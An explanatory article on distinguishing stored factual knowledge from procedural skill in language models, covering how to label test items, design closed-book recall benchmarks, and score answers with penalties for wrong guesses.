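# Facts and skills in language models: how to test each, and how to read a model that is strong on only one

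## What separates knowing a fact from having a skill

Some requests to a language model depend on facts it must already know, such as the year a company was founded or who wrote a novel. Others depend on skill in working with material the user supplies, such as summarising a report or working out what follows from a set of rules. A model can be much better at one than at the other, and a single test score can hide this, so anyone choosing a model for a job has to know which of the two a test measures.

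### Where a model's facts and skills come from

A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers first set the weights in *pretraining*, where they run a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words. *FAC2E* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining text for Google's T5 model and 16.4 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1. In *later training*, developers adjust the same weights towards useful behaviour by showing the model instructions paired with good responses, and often by rewarding it for responses that people prefer.

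A model's weights normally don't change while it is in use. The user's input goes into the *context*, which is everything the model reads before it answers, including the question, any instructions and any documents. A test consists of *items*, each a single question or task.

Researchers call the information held in a model's weights, or parameters, *parametric knowledge*. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates how such knowledge gets into the weights with a sentence giving Franklin D. Roosevelt's date of birth. During pretraining, T5 learns to fill in words blanked out of this sentence. Later it must give the date with only the question in its context, so the date can only come from the weights.

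### The two capabilities

*Fact-based capability* is the ability to give correct information that is neither in the prompt nor derivable from it, so the model must have stored it in training. *Skill-based capability* is the ability to carry out a procedure, such as summarising or inferring, on new inputs.

The first step in telling whether a test item calls for a fact or a skill is to check whether the information needed to answer it is in the prompt or follows from it. A request to multiply 312 by 47 doesn't contain the product, but anyone who can multiply can work it out from the request. By contrast, a company's founding date can't be worked out from its name.

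Facts and skills also differ in whether learning one item helps with the next. Learning to summarise one annual report (what to keep, what to drop, how to avoid adding things) helps with summarising others, while knowing that one firm was founded in 1923 doesn't help with knowing when another was founded.

There is decent evidence that models learn facts more or less one at a time. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is public, and counted how many pretraining documents stated the answer to each test question. With no supporting text in the context, the larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in over fifty documents as on those whose answers appeared in five or fewer. The smallest models got almost nothing right and showed no such pattern. This is only a correlation,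 and widely repeated answers may be easier in other ways too.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) pretrained pairs of models on the same text, except that for one model in each pair they replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. They made the same replacement when testing that model. With no names to attach facts to, the altered models did little better than chance on factual questions asked without a passage to read. When the context contained the relevant passage, an altered model with 1.7 billion weights, pretrained on 10 billion tokens, scored 42.4% on a set of factual questions called LAMA, against 36.6% for the model trained on the original text. The placeholders also mark every name in a passage, which may make answers easier to spot, so the gain in reading is weaker evidence than the loss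 of recall. Still, the change in training nearly eliminated factual recall while preserving the ability to answer from a passage, which is fairly direct evidence that the two are distinct.

The two questions can give different answers. A remembered tax rule is not in the prompt, yet it helps with thousands of tax returns.

### One founding date, asked three ways

Suppose a firm that makes pumps dates from 1923, and that somebody has written an eight-page history of it.

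One test is to ask the model for a firm's founding date without supplying any text. Roberts and colleagues called this *closed-book* question answering, after exams for which students have to memorise everything beforehand. If the model correctly answers "1923", it almost certainly stored the date, because a model rarely guesses right when it has to produce an answer rather than pick one from a list. Gu and colleagues tested a nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights on questions whose answers they could not find in the pretraining text, and it was right 0.8% of the time on one question set and 1.5% on another. However, a correct answer about one firm is not evidence that the model knows any other firm's founding date.

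A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have stored the date, or may have stored it but failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates these cases. One of its checks gives the model the original source text, cut off just before the fact, and tests whether the model completes it correctly. Success in any such setting counts as evidence that the model stored the fact. A model that passes could still fail the test for knowledge, which requires it to answer correctly however the tester phrases the question and in both directions, giving the firm's founding year and also naming the pump maker that dates from 1923.

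The grading can also be wrong. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 T5 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong, only 62% were actually wrong. In 20 cases the answer differed from the expected one only in wording, in another 20 the answer key left out acceptable answers, and 17 questions had no definite answer without the date or the article they were based on.

**The same date, with the company history supplied,** is an *open-book* item, because the context includes a text that contains the answer. (Roberts and colleagues used the term only for systems that search a large collection for the answer, and called the version with a supplied passage "reading comprehension". Later authors often use "open-book" for both.) The model only has to find the date in the text, which is a modest skill.

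As *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) points out, a model may ignore the document, recall the fact from pretraining and still get full marks. One remedy is to alter the document so that it gives 1931. A model that then answers "1931" must have read it. A cruder but useful check is to compare scores with and without the text. When Gu and colleagues gave one of the 1.9-billion-weight nanochat models a passage containing the answer, its score on questions drawn from Google searches rose from 22.6% closed-book to 49.2%.

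The model still gets half the questions wrong when the text it is given contains the answer, so an open-book failure mainly suggests a weakness in reading. The text can also cause the failure. On a second set of questions, the same model scored 55.1% with a passage taken from its pretraining data and 74.0% with the Wikipedia passage paired with the question. Adding unrelated passages also lowers accuracy. When the answer passage was placed furthest from the question, accuracy on the search questions was 44.7% with one unrelated passage and 37.8% with four. These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the pattern in the figures matters more than their level.

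To summarize an eight-page company history, a model has to select what matters, compress it and add nothing. Recalling a single stored date isn't enough. If the model succeeds, there is some reason to expect it to succeed on the next company history, provided that this one was new to it. A famous company's history may have been in the pretraining text, along with other people's summaries of it. If the model fails, its summary leaves out important points or makes claims the history doesn't support. Even a correct founding date is a mistake in the summary if the history never mentions it, because the model has recalled the date instead of taking it from the document.

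Researchers were using this contrast before the current generation of models. *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers* (2022) tests stored facts with closed-book questions, and general language ability with summarisation and translation, because these two tasks do not depend heavily on outside facts. They still depend on some, since a model that had stored nothing about what a pump or a merger is would summarise the history badly.

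### Precedents in the study of people

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) drew a similar distinction for humans in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He argued that intelligent action does not always require considering a true statement first. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to use it. Giving him a further fact about when to apply each maxim does not help, since he would have to know how to apply that fact too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that "knowledge-how cannot be built up by accumulation of pieces of knowledge-that".

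A model that could recite the rules of good summarising but still wrote bad summaries would be like the poor player. However, Ryle's distinction differs from the one between facts and skills in a model in at least two ways. First, Ryle did not count a fact as fully known unless the person could use it. Someone who has memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley, but cannot use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village along the way, does not fully know it in his sense. A closed-book question about a founding date tests only whether the model can recall the date. Second, Ryle separated skill from drill. A circus seal performs its tricks by habit, whereas a trained person can judge the performance and correct it. Skill-based capability in a model requires only that the procedure work on new material. Not all philosophers accept Ryle's division. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*,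 a later address with the same main title, questions whether there are two types of knowledge here at all. A tester does not need to settle that dispute to check whether the founding date is in the prompt.

The usual comparison from psychology is Raymond Cattell's distinction between *fluid* and *crystallised* intelligence. In *Hebb and Cattell*, Brown (2016) quotes the definitions Cattell published in 1943 and uses letters to show how much they owed to the psychologist Donald Hebb. Fluid intelligence is a general ability to perceive relations between things, new or old. Crystallised intelligence consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field", which no longer need fresh insight.

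Cattell's distinction between crystallised and fluid abilities is not quite the same as the one between facts and skills, though *FAC2E* comes close to equating them. *FAC2E* has a model first state the knowledge relevant to a question (the "crystallised" step), then say how it applies (the "fluid" step), then answer, and it grades each step separately. Many of the models tested had trouble with the fluid step. This is a sensible way to locate errors, but Cattell's crystallised abilities are habits, and habits include procedures. An accountant's practised way of reading a balance sheet is crystallised in his sense, and it is also a skill. Hebb, in a passage that Brown quotes, wrote that the contrast is "not between intelligence and knowledge" but between developing new patterns of response and using those already developed. Summarising, which models may practise at length during training,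 would probably be crystallised too.

The human evidence is also hard to apply to language models. Ghisletta and Lecerf, in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, trace most of the support for the theory to studies of development and statistical studies of how test scores vary together. Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, notes that fluid and crystallized abilities can be highly correlated in people and differ partly in how they change over a lifetime, with fluid ability peaking earlier. A model with fixed weights does not change with age, so that difference cannot be observed in it.

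### A difference of degree

Cattell held that intelligence tests always measure the two abilities in combination, and this claim does apply to tests of language models. Jin and colleagues observe that every language task draws on word meanings learned in pretraining and requires the model to process its context, if only to understand the instructions. So they arranged their tests on a scale that starts with closed-book questions, followed by open-book questions and then questions whose supplied text contradicts the stored fact. The test at the far end gives the model 32 examples, each with four whole numbers between −10 and 10 and a label, and asks it to label a new set of four numbers. A randomly chosen mathematical rule determines the labels, so facts about the world don't help.

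Even answering closed-book questions involves some procedure. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports experiments on models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, which leaves their stored knowledge unchanged. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers they could not practically reach without it, in large part because they first recalled related facts that helped them find the answer.

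Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, also treat the difference as a continuum, but theirs is based on how much a model has to transform information before it can answer. They sorted 24 tests into "knowledge-centric" and "reasoning-centric" by what most of the items in each require, and they stress that these are tendencies, since most tasks need both. On their scale, copying 1923 out of the company history sits near the knowledge end because it takes almost no transformation, even though the model need not have stored anything. "Knowledge" in a test's name can therefore refer either to where the information comes from or to how little the model has to transform it, and a tester should find out which the test's makers meant.

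Stored knowledge may also help a model read. Gu and colleagues gave nanochat models the passage containing the answer and compared questions whose answers had appeared in pretraining with questions whose answers apparently had not. One of the largest models scored 77.9% on the first group and 73.7% on the second, and the other models with more than a billion weights also did better on the first group. But the groups contain different questions, and answers common enough to appear in pretraining text may be easier, so stored knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

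## Deciding what a test item demands

Checking one founding date takes a minute, but a test may contain thousands of items, and its name often doesn't show what they demand. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, complain that most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, score a task without specifying which capability it probes, so nobody can tell from the score why a model failed. A tester who wants to know why has to label each item with what it demands, preferably before looking at any scores, because testers may be tempted to dismiss an item as trivia once a favoured model has got it wrong.

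### A labelling procedure

The labellers first agree on a background to take for granted in every item, such as ordinary vocabulary, small sums and the everyday behaviour of objects. Then, for each item, they list what else a correct answer requires that the prompt doesn't contain. Without an agreed background, the list would never end, because it would have to include even the meanings of the words in the question.

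Next they add the listed information to the prompt and check what work remains. If the model only has to find the answer in the added text, the item demands a fact. If there was nothing to add, the item demands a skill. If the model needs the added text but still has to calculate, translate or infer something from it, the item demands both.

The tester can check this judgement by running the item with and without the added text and seeing whether the answer changes. A model that already knows the fact will be right either way, so the check needs models or people who don't know it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to the catalogue of tests in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. Because the web supplies so many facts, the gap suggests that these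 questions demand more than looking something up, although some of the non-experts may have missed the right page.

For an item that comes with a passage, the tester removes the passage and sees whether the model can still answer. The result may not hold for later models. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 test meant to be unanswerable without the reference text. Llama-3.3-70B, released later, scores over 26% on it with no documents, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. A tester can therefore no longer assume that a right answer came from the text.

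Finally, two people label every item without seeing each other's labels, and the tester reports how often they agree. Raw agreement looks too good when most items are of one kind. Suppose each person calls 70 of 100 items facts and 30 skills, and they agree on 86. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 58, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

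κ = (0.86 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The tester can keep the 14 disputed items, compute each model's scores twice, counting those items once as facts and once as skills, and check whether the comparison between models changes.

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) ran a related check. They had a model write questions that each targeted one of ten abilities, then asked ten volunteers, all postgraduates or early-career researchers, which ability each question called for. The volunteers picked the intended label 92.2% of the time, with a range of 74% to 100% across abilities. These figures measure agreement with the intended label, not agreement between labellers. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary test items, which nobody wrote to be easy to sort.

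### Eight items

The questions below about Australia and the ice cream are adapted from samples that Kim and colleagues published. The two about logic appear in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), which takes them from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. The other four are illustrations.

| Item | What the prompt lacks | What to add | Label |
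|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Australia | That it is Canberra | A sentence saying so | Fact |
| Multiply 312 by 47 | Single-digit products | A multiplication table | Skill |
| Using the Python library pandas, fill the gaps in a column of numbers with the column's average | The names of the library's functions | The library's documentation | Both |
| Translate "Die Stopfbuchse tropft" from German | The word for a pump's stuffing box | A glossary entry | Both |
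| Say what happens to ice cream left in the sun | That ice cream melts | A sentence saying so | Depends on the agreed background |
| Name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof | The name | A list of fallacies with definitions | Fact |
| Find the flaw in an argument that a preschool programme which helped one group would help all children | Nothing | Nothing | Skill |
| Summarise a specialist paper on heart valves | Technical terms | A glossary | Skill, resting on some facts |

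Multiplication is hard to label as a fact or a skill. Multiplying 312 by 47 on paper requires memorised products, such as 2 × 7, that are not in the prompt. But these products follow from what the numbers mean, and the same few dozen serve for every multiplication, so it makes sense to treat them as background. The label describes what the item demands, but a model may find the answer in another way. For example, a model has almost certainly stored the answer to 7 × 8, even though it could in principle work it out. It is much less likely to recall the whole answer when the numbers are larger and arbitrary.

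Function names have to be known or looked up, because nobody can work out from the request that pandas calls its function for filling gaps "fillna". A model could understand the task and still fail because it doesn't know that name. If the tester wants to know whether the model can program, they can fix this by putting the documentation in the prompt. If the job is to write pandas code without documentation, the names are part of what the test should measure, and the item should stay as it is.

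The German sentence raises the same problem, with the added difficulty that the prompt explains none of the German. Labellers can treat common words and grammar as background, since a translator uses them in nearly every sentence, and list only "Stopfbuchse". If a model translates the sentence correctly once it has the glossary entry, it could already translate and lacked only that word.

The procedure gives a less clear answer for common-sense items. Adding "ice cream melts in the sun" to the prompt gives away the answer, as in the Canberra example, so the item demands a fact under the strict definition. Yet a model can also apply what it knows about heat to butter, candles and snow. Labellers have to decide in advance whether such knowledge counts as background, and report that decision with the results. Nwadike and colleagues put some common-sense questions in a separate category, "comprehension",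 between memorisation and reasoning. Their example asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and a strong association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option.

The two logic items share a subject heading but test different things. Nwadike and colleagues point out that someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" typically can't derive it from the question about missing evidence. That seems right for an open question, but the original offers four options, and a reader with no training in logic might connect "lack of evidence" with "ignorance". Removing the options makes it a purer test of recall. The preschool item requires no terminology. The model has to understand the argument and work out which option exposes the gap in it, which is that the investigators had unknowingly included many children with other earlier schooling.

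Even a well-founded skill label assumes that the item is new to the model. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of one type and another that has seen 10,000. The next problem of that type may require the first model to reason, while the second may only have to complete a familiar pattern.

### Facts without names

Gu, Bhat and colleagues use a simpler rule that would save much of this work. They count knowledge as factual only if it is tied to a named entity, such as the years of Barack Obama's presidency. They call everything else "domain-general", including arithmetic, physical laws and the concept of a university. In practice, a named entity is a proper noun, or anything that name-recognition software identifies, so a program can apply the rule to thousands of items.

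The rule gives the expected result for Canberra, the multiplication and the preschool argument. It fails for "appeal to ignorance" and "fillna", which a model must have stored even though they are not proper nouns. It might classify "Stopfbuchse" correctly, but only because German capitalises every noun. The failures matter most in technical subjects. The boiling point of ethanol and the antidote to paracetamol poisoning are facts that a model can't derive from the question, and neither involves a named person, place or organisation. A tester who labelled a medical exam this way would classify much memorised pharmacology as skill.

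*SYNTHWORLDS* is meant to compare a model's performance on real entities with its performance on the same material under invented names. The model can use domain-general knowledge in both versions, so the effect of that knowledge should largely cancel out of the comparison. Its influence is therefore not really a fault in *SYNTHWORLDS*, though it still affects any single score.

Medical exams need labelling question by question. "Which drug counteracts paracetamol poisoning?" requires a fact. A question that describes a patient's symptoms and blood results and asks what to do next usually requires both facts and skill. Adding the relevant treatment guideline to the prompt would show how much of the difficulty was recall.

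### What the names of tests hide

Instead of reading the items, Kim and colleagues tried to find out what ten well-known tests demand by damaging models and seeing which scores fell. They worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each of ten abilities, among them deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of long-term knowledge, they had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They used these to estimate how much each weight mattered to the ability, by multiplying the weight by the rate at which the model's error changed with it. Then they set the most important 1.024% of the weights in one type of layer to zero and ran the ten tests again. The "ability impact score" is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappears:

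impact = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy by chance)

If a model scores 65% on a four-option test before the damage and 61% after it, the impact is 4/40, or 0.10.

Most of the tests drew on several abilities. For the Llama model, all ten kinds of damage lowered the score on eight of the ten tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, damage to long-term knowledge had the largest impact, at 0.091, compared with 0.060 for damage to quantitative reasoning. On LogiQA, damage to long-term knowledge very slightly improved the score. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside facts lead a model towards plausible but invalid options, since the premises contain everything needed to answer.

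There are reasons not to rely on the exact rankings. Elsewhere, the paper gives GSM8K accuracies of 77.3% before the damage to quantitative reasoning and 74.2% after it, which by the formula is an impact of 0.040, not 0.060. That difference is about two-thirds of the gap between quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge. Natural Questions Open asks for facts without supplying a passage, yet damage to spatial reasoning, temporal reasoning and recall from a passage each had a larger impact on it than damage to long-term knowledge. This suggests that the method doesn't isolate abilities cleanly, and zeroing any 1% of those weights may cause some of the same losses.

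The questions that define the abilities are also imperfect. One sample in the instructions to o4-mini states that Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Charlie's teacher, and gives "His grandmother" as Alice's correct relation to Charlie. The volunteers judged which ability a question tested, so their 92.2% isn't evidence that the answers are correct.

Researchers often group CommonsenseQA and Natural Questions Open together as "knowledge" tests, but someone choosing between the Llama and Qwen models for their "knowledge" would pick a different model depending on which test they used. The undamaged Llama model scored 77.1% on CommonsenseQA and 17.9% on Natural Questions Open, while the undamaged Qwen model scored 82.7% and 4.7%, so this comparison doesn't depend on the damage method. Some of the gap between the tests comes from their format, since CommonsenseQA offers five options and Natural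 Questions Open offers none, but format alone doesn't easily explain why Qwen is ahead on one and far behind on the other.

Some test makers now do part of the sorting themselves. HLE-Diamond is a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Its makers divided its 1,000 questions evenly into reasoning and knowledge questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* provides for a separate score on each half, which is much more informative than a single total. However, the methodology doesn't give a rule for assigning questions to the halves, so anyone relying on the split would do well to label a sample from each first. The even split also isn't evidence of how often hard academic questions demand recall.

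Of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, 272 include images. When a model can't take images, Artificial Analysis gives it only the text of these questions but still grades it on all 1,000, so a low score on either half may partly reflect images the model never received.

### Do skills rest on knowledge?

A critic could accept all these labels and still call the division artificial, because people and models use what they know whenever they read, summarise or infer. The best-known evidence is Recht and Leslie's (1988) study of schoolchildren, *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*. They chose 64 pupils aged roughly 12 to 14 from one American school and divided them into four groups of 16 by reading ability (good or poor) and knowledge of baseball (high or low). Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning, re-enacted it with wooden figures, retold it, and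 later summarised it.

Knowledge of baseball made a large difference. Poor readers who knew the game included an average of 30.4 correct ideas from the passage in their summaries, while good readers who didn't know it averaged 14.5. The poor readers' summaries were also closer to those of semi-professional players, scoring 9.1 out of 19 against 3.9. Reading ability had no statistically significant effect.

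The study is small, though, and *Some context on context* (2020), an essay on reading research, cautions that many people who invoke it know only a simplified, second-hand version. Good readers did somewhat better than poor readers with similar knowledge. Among pupils who knew little about baseball, good readers recalled 68.4 ideas when retelling the story and poor readers recalled 48.4. With 16 pupils in a group, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that reading ability didn't matter. Recht and Leslie had also made the reading easy by simplifying the text, excluding pupils with very weak vocabularies and letting pupils ask about unfamiliar words. The pupils summarised from memory, whereas a model usually has the document in its context while it writes. Knowing baseball may help someone who has to remember a game more than it helps someone who can look back at the page.

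The objection is right that skill in summarising is not independent of knowledge, but a tester can still measure the two separately. Recht and Leslie measured reading ability with a standard test and knowledge of baseball with a quiz, which teachers read aloud so as not to penalise poor readers. They needed both measurements to compare poor readers who knew the game with good readers who didn't.

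A tester can supply or withhold particular facts, but every test relies on word meanings the model learned in pretraining, so a score for summarising always measures how well a model summarises given some background. With a paper on heart valves, a tester can find out how much the missing terminology matters by comparing summaries written with and without a glossary. If the glossary helps a great deal, the model's weak summaries of cardiology papers are poor evidence of how well it would summarise a company history.

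## Testing recall of facts

Once the labels show which items require facts, the tester has to decide which facts to ask about. Nobody can check everything a model may have stored, so a recall test samples from a population of facts, and its score estimates recall for that population only. For a pump dealer, the population might be the products and founding dates of every pump maker in Europe. A general-purpose test needs a broader one, which its makers have to define.

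### Choosing the facts

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests from Google. One of them, FACTS Parametric, draws its 2,104 closed-book questions from facts that many users ask about and that Wikipedia states. Developers are widely assumed to include Wikipedia in their pretraining text, so a model that gets an answer wrong probably had the chance to learn the right one. Questions about popular topics were easy, so instead of sampling at random, the makers picked the least common topics among those that enough users had asked about.

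When question writers choose the topics, a test can end up with too many questions on one narrow subject. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 hard factual questions written by people hired for the task. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that 119 of them ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that happened to know those dates would gain almost three percentage points, which would reveal very little about its knowledge of anything else.

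SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up successor to SimpleQA with 1,000 questions. Haas and colleagues allowed only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and balanced the topics and answer types, since almost a third of the original questions asked for a date. They also dropped 809 questions because the source websites restricted how AI companies may use their content. As a result, the benchmark tests recall of facts from less restrictive websites.

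### Writing and checking the questions

Each question needs one answer that won't change. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, gives the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met. "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so question writers had to ask "which city" or "which company". They also had to ask "what year" instead of "when", and to name the season when asking about a character in a television series.

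*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used a model for this kind of editing. The model changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. FACTS Parametric has similar rules, but one of its published examples asks for a boxer's record of wins, losses and draws without giving a date, so the answer will change if he fights again.

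The rule of one answer also excludes facts on which sources disagree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 such cases, including Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some websites give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best of 32 models gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one account on 45.3%. An ordinary recall test would have counted many of those one-sided answers as correct.

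Someone then has to check the reference answers. For SimpleQA, a second person answered every question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. After reviewing the mismatches by hand, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, for example because reputable sources contradicted each other. Faulty questions at that rate hardly matter when models score 40%, but they could account for most of the wrong answers when models score 95%.

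For FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, first answered each question using web search. Three people then checked the question, the proposed answer and a Wikipedia link, and discarded the question if they couldn't find a Wikipedia page that supported the answer. Three checkers are better than two, but these three could see the proposed answer, which makes a mistake easier to miss. Having a second person answer each question without seeing the proposed answer seems like the stronger check, and is probably the best use of a small budget.

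The tester has to switch off web search and other tools. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified, so a score obtained with search on is not evidence of what the model has stored.

### Why a hard test's score can't be read as a share of facts known

Cheng and colleagues wanted FACTS Parametric to stay difficult, so they gave the candidate questions to five strong open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), without search, and kept only the questions that all five got wrong.

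Keeping only the questions that a set of other models all miss makes the absolute score uninformative. Suppose that 10,000 questions meet all the other requirements and that five models all miss 2,000 of them, which become the test. A new model that can answer 95% of the 8,000 easier questions and 50% of the 2,000 hard ones can answer 86% of the full set, but it scores 50% on the test. The five models used as filters would score close to zero, however many of the other questions they can answer. So OpenAI's GPT-5 mini's score of 16.0% on FACTS Parametric does not mean that the model lacks the facts to answer 84% of what users ask.

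SimpleQA Verified shows how much the choice of questions can change the same model's score. Near the end of the clean-up, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that all the leading models they used as a filter had answered correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6.

A filter can also distort comparisons between models. Haas and colleagues picked out hard questions using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three of the models they tested did significantly worse on the new test than on the old one: GPT-4o itself, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Related models probably tend to miss the same questions, so a filter built on one model lowers the scores of related models too. FACTS Parametric avoids the most obvious version of this problem because it filters with non-proprietary models and its main results cover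 only proprietary ones.

### Turning answers into scores

A judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) compares each response with the expected answer. This works well for short factual answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge on two.

Numerical answers are harder to grade because it isn't obvious how close they need to be. Haas and colleagues wrote an acceptable range into each numerical answer. Counts up to 50 generally have to be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and quantities above 10,000 by about 5%. Cheng and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each response three times and average the grades. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also one of the models being tested, which could bias the grades, but a panel of judges from three companies produced the same ranking.

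Let N be the number of questions, c the number of correct answers and w the number of wrong ones. The rest are mostly abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says it doesn't know. The usual scores are:

accuracy = c / N

attempted accuracy = c / (c + w)

F1 = 2 × accuracy × attempted accuracy / (accuracy + attempted accuracy)

hallucination rate = w / (N − c)

net score = 100 × (c − w) / N

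F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. It lies closer to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high F1 by answering only the few questions it is sure about. The hallucination rate and net score follow Jackson and colleagues' definitions. Some tests have a separate grade for partly correct answers, which these two formulas count as neither correct nor wrong.

GPT-5 mini is a good model for trying the formulas because it abstained so often. On FACTS Parametric, its accuracy was 16.0% and it abstained on 67.6% of the questions, so it attempted 32.4%. Its attempted accuracy should therefore be 16.0 / 32.4, or 49.4%. The published figure is 49.6%. Rounding could explain the difference, as could the few responses the judge could not grade. Using the published figure, F1 is 2 × 16.0 × 49.6 / (16.0 + 49.6) = 24.2, which matches the published score.

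The table compares GPT-5 mini with three other OpenAI models. The first four columns of figures come from Cheng and colleagues. The last two are calculated from them by counting every response that was neither correct nor an abstention as wrong.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Abstention (%) | Attempted accuracy (%) | F1 | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 95.6 | 15.9 |
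| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 70.0 | 24.7 |
| o4-mini | 20.4 | 10.5 | 22.9 | 21.6 | 86.8 | −48.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 24.2 | 19.5 | −0.4 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini, but it gave wrong answers to 69% of all the questions, compared with 16% for GPT-5 mini. This difference, which accuracy alone does not show, makes GPT-5 mini much safer to ask for most purposes.

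### When guessing pays

How often a model abstains depends partly on what its developers rewarded in training, and the scoring rule determines whether abstaining or guessing looks better. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly.

Under plain accuracy, a guess with probability p of being correct scores p points on average, and an abstention scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero, so a model maximizes its expected accuracy by never abstaining.

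The net score subtracts a point for each error. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. More generally, if the penalty for an error is k points, guessing raises the expected score when p is greater than k / (1 + k). Wei and colleagues suggest a penalty of 9 points for users who want a model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Jackson and colleagues mention a milder penalty of half a point, which would make guessing worthwhile when p is above one third.

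F1 is less strict about wrong guesses than it looks. Wei and colleagues show that a model can always raise its expected F1 by guessing when it is more than 50% sure, but the threshold is usually lower. With c correct answers, w wrong answers and a abstentions, F1 is 2c / (2c + 2w + a). Turning an abstention into a guess with probability p of being right adds p to the expected number of correct answers and 1 to the denominator, so the guess raises expected F1 if p is greater than about half the model's current F1. GPT-5 mini, with an F1 of 24.2%, would gain by guessing on any question where it has more than about a 12% chance of being right. F1 therefore encourages weak models to guess even when they are probably wrong, and a tester who cares about wrong answers should use an explicit penalty instead.

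For the test to be fair, the prompt should also tell the model the rules. The instructions for AA-Omniscience state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Without an instruction like this, a low abstention rate may just mean that the model answered as if guessing carried no penalty.

### Current scores

AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, is the best source for comparing current models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and only an expert in the field was meant to know the answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions could favour it and related models, if they handle its wording more easily.

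When the test came out in late 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%, and only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, which is a weakness of the net score, although no real model declined more than 58% of the questions.

On the current version, v1.1, Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. This version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The rise from 39% to 79% therefore, if anything, understates the progress.

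These two figures also show how Claude Fable 5.2 behaves when it doesn't know. If it is right on 79% of the questions and its net score is 67, it must be wrong on about 12%, which leaves about 9% on which it abstained or gave a partial answer. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 12 / 21, or 57%, so even the leading model gives a wrong answer on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

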